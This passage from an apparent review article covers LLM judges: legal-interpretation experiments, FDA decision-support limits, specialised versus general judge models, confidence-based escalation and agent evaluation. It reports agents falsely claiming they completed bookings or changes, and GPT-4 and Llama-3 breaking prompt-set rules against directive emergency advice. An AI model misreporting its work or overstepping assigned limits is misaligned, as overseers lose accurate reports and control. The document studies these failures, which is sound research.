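Agreement on all nine wordings is a harsh standard. One of them asks whether the model disagrees that the person is not covered, which is confusing for people too. But when the researchers dropped the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were still unanimous in only 33% of cases. GPT-4 did much better than the small models. It gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios, but under all nine in only five scenarios.

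Instruction tuning might be expected to help, since it teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. Its effect on the simplest question, which ends "yes or no?", was erratic:

| Model | "Covered" verdicts before instruction tuning (of 138) | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 138 | 138 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 127 | 53 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 80 | 0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 28 | 59 |
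| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 39 | 131 |

A majority of people said "covered" in 84 scenarios. Tuning brought the largest Llama model closer to that number, but it made the 8-billion-parameter one reject every claim. Tuning also widened the range of probabilities that the largest model gave to "covered", from between 0.21 and 0.48 to between 0.02 and 0.85. Its answers look more decisive after tuning, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

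The human answers came from more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, about 30 for each scenario. Purushothama and colleagues used R², which runs from 0 (no fit) to 1 (perfect fit), to measure how well a straight line through each model's probabilities accounted for the share of people who said "covered". Only the two largest instruction-tuned models exceeded 0.5 on their best wording, GPT-4 with 0.60 and Llama with 0.52. Tuning did improve the fit for the largest Llama model, whose best R² before tuning was 0.25.

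GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority human verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is a generous estimate because the researchers set the probability cut-off using the same human answers. In one case that GPT-4 got wrong, an artist fills a bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in it. The tub cracks, the paint ruins the walls, and the policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people did.

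All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and most had little training beyond instruction tuning. The gap between GPT-4 and the small models suggests that newer models would be steadier. Models of that period also varied in their answers without any rewording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard questions from real cases to leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even with the randomness setting at zero.

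In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether legal text in eight Ninth Circuit cases was ambiguous, and compared its answers with the court's rulings rather than with survey answers. The model disagreed with the court half the time, as coin flips would be expected to. With only eight cases, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

### What the defenders answer

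Newsom has since narrowed the claim. In *Deleon* the models have an "auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools, and Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* quotes Newsom's view that "it would be myopic to ignore them." The experiment by Purushothama and colleagues bears on how a judge has used these models, because Newsom asked ChatGPT about the trampoline as well as the definition of "landscaping." A defender could still object that the experiment asked only for verdicts on sets of facts, since a model could define "landscaping" sensibly and yet misjudge whether a particular trampoline counts.

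Hoffman and Arbel argue that a model need not be perfectly accurate if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. This is probably the central point in dispute, and the experiments do not settle it because they did not test judges or dictionaries the same way. Judges may be swayed by wording too. But a lawyer has a limited number of dictionaries to choose from, while with a model they can try a hundred phrasings of a question in an afternoon and submit the one that gives the answer they want. Critics call this prompt shopping.

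Supporters have proposed safeguards against this. The University of Alabama's *Thinking the Unthinkable* recommends that judges consult several models, publish the prompts and replies, and treat the output only as advice. Publishing one prompt doesn't reveal others the judge tried and discarded, so a judge would do better to choose a set of wordings in advance and report every result. Consulting several models would reveal disagreements, which were common in the insurance test, but not which model was right.

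Two further criticisms would apply even if the answers were perfectly stable. In *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object that private interests shape the models, so a company's training choices could influence what a court takes to be common usage. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) focuses on how convincing the replies are. People accept judges' opinions largely because they show principled reasoning from the sources to a conclusion, but a model can write persuasive legal prose without having done that reasoning. A model instructed to interpret can therefore produce text that reads like interpretation whether or not it followed the method.

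### The line between advice and a medical device

In medicine the limits of the adviser's role are partly written into law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, but a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding, sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet to be exempt:

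1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

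A chat assistant is most likely to break the third and fourth criteria. Under the third, software may offer a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, but it may not replace or direct the doctor's judgment. Until this year, a single specific recommendation generally counted as too directive. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now decline to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

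The exemption doesn't cover emergencies. The FDA reasons that a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation, and that people under time pressure rely more on automated suggestions. For example, the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but this leniency doesn't extend to software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that advises patients or caregivers directly also counts as a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce the rules against all of it.

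Each criterion depends on what the software is *intended* to do. General assistants have stayed outside the device rules mainly because their makers say the assistants are not for medical advice. That position is becoming harder to maintain. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is already an unregulated device, because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms.

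### Telling a model to stay within the criteria

If a prompt could keep a general model within these criteria, a hospital could use one for decision support without seeking device authorisation. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with the 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. In the prompt, they told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation and must "adhere strictly" to two rules. It could only give information to support a health care professional, and it could not replace or direct that person's judgment. They added that a specific diagnosis or directive would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

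Each model then received three requests in turn. The first was about preventive care, the second was about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and the third added a plea from a desperate intern. The requests covered five medical specialties and were repeated five times, so each model gave 25 replies to each request. The researchers then repeated the procedure with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's earlier guidance.

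On preventive care, every final reply followed the rules. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke them in all 25 replies and Llama-3 in 52%, by naming a diagnosis or a treatment. The 48 examples did not change these overall rates. With the intern's plea, GPT-4 broke the rules somewhat less often than in the emergencies without it, in 80% of replies under the short prompt and 68% under the long one. Llama-3 did worse with the extra examples, going from 36% under the short prompt to 76% under the long one.

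Breaking the rules here often meant telling someone to give naloxone for an overdose or epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction, which many people would want an assistant to do. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although their list includes Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat. Even good advice counts as a failure to confine the models, because it broke an explicit rule that singled out emergencies.

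The study is a limited test of products because it covered two models and two styles of prompt, and the researchers seem to have typed the rules into ordinary chat sessions. A hospital would put them in a system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Developers train models to give these instructions more weight. The FDA's new leniency about single recommendations would probably not change the emergency results, because time-critical advice still fails the fourth criterion.

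In a few of the preventive-care replies, Llama-3 began to give a specific directive, but an apology then replaced the text. A separate filter that checks the output seems to have done this, though the study doesn't establish the cause. If so, some of the compliance even in the easy cases came from software outside the model.

### What an instruction changes

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are now old, and a current model may follow the same prompt far more reliably. The large 2026 evaluations of judges don't test this. *Reliability without Validity* collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models to assess their agreement with reference labels, consistency and biases. A model could do well on all three and still answer a question outside its assigned scope. A direct test would put the limits in a system prompt, mix permitted requests with forbidden and urgent ones, and count needless refusals as well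 as oversteps, since a model that refused everything would never overstep.

Such a test would also need many trials. If a model stays within its rules in 25 replies out of 25, as GPT-4 did on preventive care, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, assuming the replies are independent. To lower it to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 replies without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of request tested.

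An instruction changes how likely each reply is but, unlike a schema, rules nothing out. That may be enough for routine requests, and auditors can check the replies against a written scope. But the rest of the conversation and habits from training, such as helping people in distress, can work against the instruction. An instruction may also fail to change how a model decides. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated case that researchers had earlier given to professional judges. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent, and no prompt that Posner and Saran tried made it decide more like the judges.

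The instruction does not change the model's abilities. When GPT-4 kept to general information about preventive care, it could still provide the information about intravenous antibiotics that it gave one request later. Weissman and colleagues therefore call for new methods that hold a model to an approved use while preserving its flexibility. They also raise the possibility of authorising "generalized" decision support, but acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to assess a system with such a broad purpose.

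European regulators face a similar difficulty. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt explain that EU medical device law requires a provider to define the intended use first, then estimate, reduce and monitor the resulting risks. They argue that medical language models are hard to fit into this procedure, even after developers have specialised and restricted them with tuning and prompts. A risk assessment that starts from the intended use can easily miss what the model can still do outside it.

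## Do models trained only to judge outperform general ones?

By 2024 several research groups had fine-tuned small open models on thousands of verdicts and reported that these models judged about as well as GPT-4. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four of these judges, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on tasks outside their training and concluded that each had become a classifier for one task. JudgeLM and PandaLM compared two answers, Prometheus scored one answer at a time, and Auto-J could do either.

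Prometheus did well on the test its makers built, where its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But when Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test, it was right only 24.6% of the time. When it scored each answer separately and the higher score won, it was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for JudgeLM. JudgeLM also did poorly on Prometheus's task, with a correlation of 0.40. Auto-J, which was trained both to score single answers and to compare pairs, generalized better and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

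On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is the worse one, the four judges were right between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 was right between 64.2% and 76.6% of the time.

The judges also responded poorly to new instructions. Auto-J detected factual errors in 58.3% of cases with a prompt written for that purpose and 59.6% with its usual prompt. When prompted to reason before answering, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual format and did not reason first. Huang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had destroyed the ability to follow instructions, but a tailored prompt did raise Auto-J's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 71.8% to 86.9%.

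The best evidence that these judges were classifiers comes from comparing them with a model built for classification. Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small older model that labels text but doesn't write it, on the same data as the judges. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost as much as JudgeLM, but on Auto-J's test it scored 31.7% to Auto-J's 53.6%. Huang and colleagues' own judges also agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4, whether they wrote their verdicts or only output a label (F1 of about 83 to 85, against 65). The training data seems to have shaped the verdicts more than the kind of model did.

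Fine-tuning had therefore restricted these models' abilities without anyone choosing which to remove, and they lost some of their ability to apply an unfamiliar rubric, which a judge needs. This doesn't have to happen to every fine-tuned judge. The four were built on early Llama models, and OpenAI's later gpt-oss-safeguard models kept nearly all of their general ability.

### How trained judges go out of date

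A judge trained on today's answers will soon have to mark answers from better models. To measure the effect of this change, Singh and colleagues divided nine answer-writing models into two groups. The weak group, mostly older models, solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on the first attempt, and the strong group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers then trained judges from three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B) using three methods (supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the two combined). They did this for the mathematics problems and again for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

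Their main measure is

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

where J_weak is a judge trained on answers from weak models, and the subscript of Acc gives the group whose answers it is marking. A judge that is right on 60% of weak pairs and 54% of strong pairs has a FutureProof of −6 points. On the mathematics problems the value was negative for all nine combinations of base model and recipe, with no clear pattern as to which did worst.

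At least part of the loss behind a negative value must come from the mismatch between the answers in training and those in the test. Judges trained on strong answers also did worse on weak answers than on strong ones, in eight of the nine combinations. If the only cause were that strong models make subtler mistakes, these judges should have done better on the weak answers. The loss was larger for judges trained on weak answers and tested on strong ones, so strong answers may also be somewhat harder to mark.

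Judges trained on old data can be less accurate on newer, stronger answers. On strong answers, a Mistral 24B judge trained with DPO on strong answers was 7.6 points more accurate than one trained the same way on weak answers. The gain was 4.3 points for Ministral 8B, and it was small with supervised fine-tuning. Instead of starting again, a developer can train the old judge further on new answers, which gave almost the same benefit for two of the three base models.

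Singh and colleagues found that nearly every judge was also less accurate on questions it had never seen than on new answers to questions from its training set, and they describe the drops as large. Mistral 24B lost the most under each training recipe, and supervised fine-tuning usually led to the smallest losses. Each question had one correct answer, so a judge could partly rely on remembering it. These experiments compare fine-tuned judges with each other, so they do not show whether a general model would have done better.

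### A small judge that beat larger ones

By August 2026 a new training method had produced a much better small judge. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write out a discussion among several imaginary judges before giving a verdict.

Qian and colleagues first had a panel of real models judge pairs of chatbot answers. In one example, the question was how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both answers were 16 hours. One panel member preferred the clearer answer, but another pointed out that shirts dry at the same time, so both answers were wrong. After a discussion, a final judge called it a tie. They kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the verdict people had given, and fine-tuned Qwen3 to reproduce them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct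 verdict, a useful discussion, efficiency and the right format. An optional last step adapted the judge to a particular field with 200 to 500 labelled examples.

| Judge | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 63.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | General | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| Think-J 32B | Specialised | 63.7% | 90.5% | 79.8% | 40.2% |
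| Skywork-Critic 70B | Specialised | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| JudgePanel 14B | Specialised | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |
| JudgePanel 14B, adapted to each benchmark's field | Specialised | 77.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 46.7% |

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer to a hard problem. RewardBench covers ordinary preferences in chat, safety and reasoning, RM-Bench tests small differences in content, and PPE contains preferences in many languages. The eight older specialised judges in the comparison did not consistently beat the general models, and one general model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, had a better average rank than all eight. The new judge beat every model tested on all four benchmarks, even without the adaptation step.

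However, none of the general models in this comparison was a frontier model. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs used in *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B was right 66.4% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.6% of the time. The main comparison also leaves out the original Qwen3 14B, before it was trained as a judge, so part of JudgePanel's lead over older models may come from starting with a newer model.

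### Jev against sixteen other judges

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, did include frontier models. It compared Jev, the decision-only judge from TypeSafe AI, with fourteen language models and two reward models. The language models received the same instructions as Jev and had to return a verdict and a probability for each label, without an explanation. Those capable of reasoning could do so before answering, usually at a low setting.

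On 4,850 judgments from three public benchmarks, Jev was right 88.3% of the time and GPT-6 90.0%. Jev came eighth among the fifteen language-model judges. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6 cost $12.18, or 277 times as much. Jev's median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6. GPT-6 was the most expensive judge in the study but not the most accurate. GPT-5.6 was right 91.1% of the time and cost half as much as GPT-6, which is still about 138 times as much as Jev.

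The small overall gap depends on the mix of tasks. About 62% of the judgments came from HaluEval, where the judge checks a short answer against supplied evidence, and 31% came from RewardBench. Only 7% came from JudgeBench, where Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%. If the three benchmarks counted equally, Jev would be about 5 points behind. Sorting the judgments by the skill they test, and adding some from RM-Bench, gives a clearer picture:

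| What the judgment tests | Jev | GPT-6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a chat reply | 86.1% | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 96.5% | 94.5% | +2.1 |
| Answering acceptable requests | 88.3% | 89.9% | −1.6 |
| Factual support in supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% | −1.1 |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9% | 90.9% | −7.0 |
| Code | 78.8% | 91.7% | −12.9 |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 96.2% | −14.3 |
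| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% | −27.6 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a judge can tell the verdict directly from the text or has to derive it. Both judges were almost perfect at spotting bugs visible in code, but Jev fell 21.4 points behind on competition problems, where they had to trace what a program would do.

In one JudgeBench problem, the judge must work out how far a parachutist falls before reaching 95% of terminal speed. The distance is

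h = −m · ln(1 − 0.95²) / (2k)

which comes to 345 metres for a mass m of 80 and a drag constant k of 0.27. One response chooses 345 metres after a faulty derivation, and the other arrives at 270. Jev gave the wrong response a probability of 0.91, while GPT-6 gave the right one 0.94. Jev might have been penalising the faulty derivation, since the rubric mentions valid reasoning as well as correctness. But when Li and colleagues told Jev to put the final answer first on every JudgeBench pair, its accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.4%.

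Faulty labels don't explain the gap on hard problems either. A member of the research team re-examined the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 disagreed, without seeing the benchmark's labels or the judges' verdicts. One of the authors then checked the doubtful cases again. The final human verdicts agreed with GPT-6 on 57 pairs and with Jev on one, and 11 pairs remained undecided. In the same check on samples from the easier benchmarks, GPT-6 led by 3.0 points on RewardBench and 2.5 on HaluEval, so label errors explain some of Jev's apparent parity there.

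### Specialised training or time to reason?

Unlike Jev, GPT-6 is a general model and can reason before it answers. That reasoning seems to account for much of the gap on hard problems. In Subramanian's comparison, GPT-5.6 scored almost nine points lower on the same 350 JudgeBench pairs when it had to answer immediately. GPT-4.1, an older general model that doesn't reason first, scored 71.7% in the study by Li and colleagues, which is below Jev.

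A fairer test of specialised training holds the base model fixed. Li and colleagues ran nine open decision-only judges that various developers had fine-tuned from Qwen3.8 27B, which scored between 85.2% and 89.0% on the 4,850 judgments. The original model scored 83.5% when software read its label probabilities directly, so training to judge added 1.7 to 5.5 points. But when the original model could reason briefly before writing its verdict, its results on the three benchmarks work out at about 88.4% overall. Brief reasoning helped about as much as the best specialised training, though it cost at least $3 per 1,000 judgments.

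Restricting a model's output does not by itself produce a competent judge. Laya, a small open model, answers questions with label probabilities, as Jev does, but its English version was right on only 47.3% of RewardBench pairs, no better than chance. Skywork-Reward-V2, a specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 94.0% on RewardBench, above GPT-6's 92.5%, but its 71.1% on JudgeBench was 22 points below GPT-6. A small specialised model can therefore match or beat a frontier model on familiar preferences, but none of the specialised judges in these studies came close to the best reasoning models on hard problems.

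### Accept when confident, escalate when unsure

A developer can combine fine-tuned and general judges. In 2024, Huang and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge for the cases it was confident about and GPT-4 for the rest. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost.

Li and colleagues do the same with Jev and GPT-6. Jev's confidence, q, is its largest label probability, averaged over both orders of the answers. If q reaches a threshold τ, they use Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing Jev's verdict, and they use GPT-6's verdict instead.

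This only works if Jev tends to be unsure when it is wrong. On the 3,744 judgments where q was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. Some other judges would work poorly as a first stage. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was at least 0.9 on 68% of its errors, compared with 12% for Jev.

Li and colleagues chose τ = 0.9 using 96 pairs and then tested it on 1,610 others:

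| Test pairs | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Pairs escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

It may seem odd that escalating 31% of the pairs cost 41% of the GPT-6 fee. The reason is that the escalated pairs were more expensive than average. The study's totals imply that GPT-6 charged about $8.50 per 1,000 RewardBench pairs and $24 per 1,000 JudgeBench pairs, which are longer. About 332 RewardBench pairs and 175 JudgeBench pairs went to GPT-6, so the share of the full bill was roughly

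(332 × 8.5 + 175 × 24) / (1,340 × 8.5 + 270 × 24) ≈ 0.39

Jev's own fees add about one percentage point. Most of the rest arises because the escalated pairs cost slightly more than others in the same benchmark.

The combination beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points because the two judges make different mistakes, and some of Jev's confident verdicts were right where GPT-6's were wrong. The whole gain came from RewardBench, where the human check favoured GPT-6 more than the benchmark's labels did. Better labels might therefore erase the advantage, but they wouldn't reduce the savings, which depend only on which pairs Jev passes to GPT-6.

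### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on the task and on the second judge. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, the same 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, gave a threshold of τ = 0.7. The combination scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, because too few hard pairs reached the stronger judge.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend a more cautious rule. For each labelled pair i, let d_i be 1 if the combination is right and the stronger judge wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. With n labelled pairs, choose the lowest threshold for which

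d̄ − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the average of the d_i and s is their standard deviation. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the difference in accuracy, so the rule allows a loss of two points at most even after some bad luck in the sample. In a simulation, thresholds chosen from the average alone lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials. The cautious rule cut this to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

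They then tried the procedure live on two new sets of hard problems, using 100 labelled pairs from each to set the thresholds. One set combined five kinds of problem, including mathematics, code and science, and the other was the rest of JudgeBench. On the 570 test pairs, Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. The combination also scored 90.2%, but because most of the pairs were hard, it escalated 74% of them and saved only a quarter of the cost.

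Li and colleagues' two sets of JudgeBench results can also be compared with JudgePanel's on all 620 pairs. GPT-6 was right on about 94% of them and Jev on about 76%, while Qian and colleagues reported 74.5% for their judge, or 77.9% after adaptation. The prompts differed, so small gaps mean little, but GPT-6's lead of at least 16 points is too large to dismiss.

### Where confidence misleads

A judge's confidence is least useful when the judge is wrong for a reason it doesn't detect. RM-Bench presents the same content in plain and elaborate styles. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, Jev's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Li and colleagues found that the error rate among Jev's confident verdicts (q of at least 0.9) also rose, from 1.5% when the right answer was the more elaborate one to 7.9% when the wrong answer was. A threshold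 of 0.99 would have matched GPT-6's accuracy on these harder pairs, but would have required escalating 76% of them.

The models' confidence was useless when they judged long answers without reference material. Li and colleagues asked Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether general chatbot replies contained false statements. Jev was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and GPT-5.4 was right 56.0% of the time with an average confidence of 0.96. A randomly chosen correct verdict from Jev had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 49.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, so no confidence threshold would have helped. A stronger second judge might not have helped either, since GPT-5.4 was hardly better than Jev.

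Escalation can't correct an error that both judges make. GPT-6 repeated 15 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues also describe a less favourable study of Jev by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, who paired it with three low-priced language models. Those models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, and the combination was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

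### Why agreement and consistency are not enough

The most common measure of a judge in these comparisons is how often its verdicts match human labels. A judge can score high on this measure without using the answers at all. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with ties allowed. A rule that always returned the most common label matched people 66.0% of the time, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 68.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve judges. The rule did well because people very often called a tie, especially on safety.

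Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a judge that always returns the same label gets 0 however common that label is. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, *Reliability without Validity* reports raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between the two measures was 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges.

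Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the raw agreement of 0.849 and the kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement would have to be 0.69, which is implausibly high for labels spread fairly evenly over A, B and tie. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them, and judges often get ties wrong. The low kappas still matter, because a judge that can't recognise a tie will report differences in quality that people don't see.

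Consistency is an even weaker test. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run. *Reliability without Validity* found a milder form of this in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts despite having a strong position bias.

A judge can also give reasons that support a wrong verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues asked both people and judges to explain their preferences. The judges' reasons supported their own verdicts even when people disagreed, and asking for reasons did not reliably bring the verdicts closer to human preferences. Ten of the twelve judges also chose longer answers more often than people did.

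Even with a sound measure, a judge's results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on all the benchmarks. Settings can also matter. On 350 JudgeBench pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% in *Reliability without Validity* and 87.4% in the study by Li and colleagues, who ran it with little reasoning. A developer choosing between a specialised judge and a general one should therefore test each on labelled cases from the intended task, using the same settings as in practice.

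## Does an evaluator have to take actions to judge well?

The judges in those comparisons only read text, which is usually enough to choose between two chatbot answers. But an AI agent's results often lie outside the text. An agent's report that it cancelled a customer's flight and issued a refund can look perfect while the airline's database still shows the booking. A judge that reads only the transcript can't query the database, run the agent's code or open a file the agent says it saved.

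You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe a judge that only reads as a function

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the work under evaluation, C is everything else in the prompt, such as the rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. Two kinds of evidence can be missing from x and C. One is the state of the world after the agent has finished, such as files, database records and what is on the screen. The other is a fact the model doesn't know, such as whether a stated drug dose matches current prescribing information. Jev's difficulty with mathematics was different, because there the text contained everything the judge needed to derive the answer.

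*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes Mozilla.ai's tests of guardrails, which are evaluators that filter a model's output, on answers to refugees and asylum seekers. A guardrail that only read the text could not tell whether a recommended charity existed or whether a law was still in force, and it often approved answers that depended on such facts.

### Why judges believe an agent's account

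Agents often misreport their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. Judges then tend to pass attempts that failed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts these false passes into three types. The judge accepts a screen that only resembles the right one, overlooks an unfinished part of the task, or misses a condition such as "cheapest".

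Judges sometimes pass a failed attempt even though the transcript contains evidence of the failure. In one of the airline cases that Quinn and colleagues examined, the booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up", and the agent then told the customer that it had booked the flight. A judge with a generic rubric passed the attempt. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that confident claims of success mislead judges regardless of the actual outcome, but that a lightweight classifier can detect these failures, which suggests that the transcripts contain signs of failure that the judges miss.

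In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues gave models a research report or a coding agent's transcript and asked whether it met a single requirement. Scores average accuracy on met and unmet requirements. On reports, the best model scored 94.7% and human annotators scored 94.5%. On transcripts, the best model scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. The researchers had removed requirements that nobody could settle from the available text, so these results show how well models can judge by careful reading when the evidence is present.

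### A better rubric instead of access

If the judge overlooks evidence in the transcript, a better rubric might be enough. RubricForge builds on this idea by rewriting a frozen judge's rubric without giving the judge access to the agent's environment. Quinn and colleagues add a practical reason for withholding access. In a working business, the most direct test of an agent's work might issue a real refund or place a real order.

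The improvement on the customer-service test came from three transcripts, all from the airline desk. One was the failed booking. In another, the agent described the savings from downgrading a customer's seats but never made the change. In the third, the agent promised a certificate without verifying the order. The new rubric requires evidence that the agent completed the request, and the judge using it marked all three as failures. Quinn and colleagues write that the judge over-credited "about half as often", but false passes fell from nine to six, a reduction of one third. On a simulated shopping site, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 among 47 failures.

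With either rubric, the judge also recognised only two of the ten successful customer-service attempts. Marking every attempt as a failure would have produced no false passes and been right 83.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the judge with the new rubric. A low rate of false passes therefore doesn't by itself make a judge useful. The same small model acted as agent and judge, so a stronger judge might do better with the same rubric.

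The argument about refunds and orders applies to tests that change something. Looking up a booking after the agent has finished changes nothing, and it would have settled the case of the failed booking.

### How an agentic judge works

An agentic judge carries out checks and uses the results before it gives a verdict. The survey by You and colleagues represents the process as a loop:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t), o_t = Ω(a_t), s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), ŷ = g(s_T)

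Here s_t is the judge's state, a record of the case and its findings so far. The policy π picks the next check, a_t, and Ω returns the result, o_t. The update u adds the result to the record. When checking ends at step T, g turns the record into a verdict.

In an example from *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States in 2024, and an AI research tool lists *The Beekeeper* among them. Another model splits the answer into separate films so that the judge can check one film against one criterion. The judge then opens a box-office page that the answer cites and finds the Chinese release date, 12 January. It finds the same date for the United States on Wikipedia, confirms both on a third page, and marks the film as correct.

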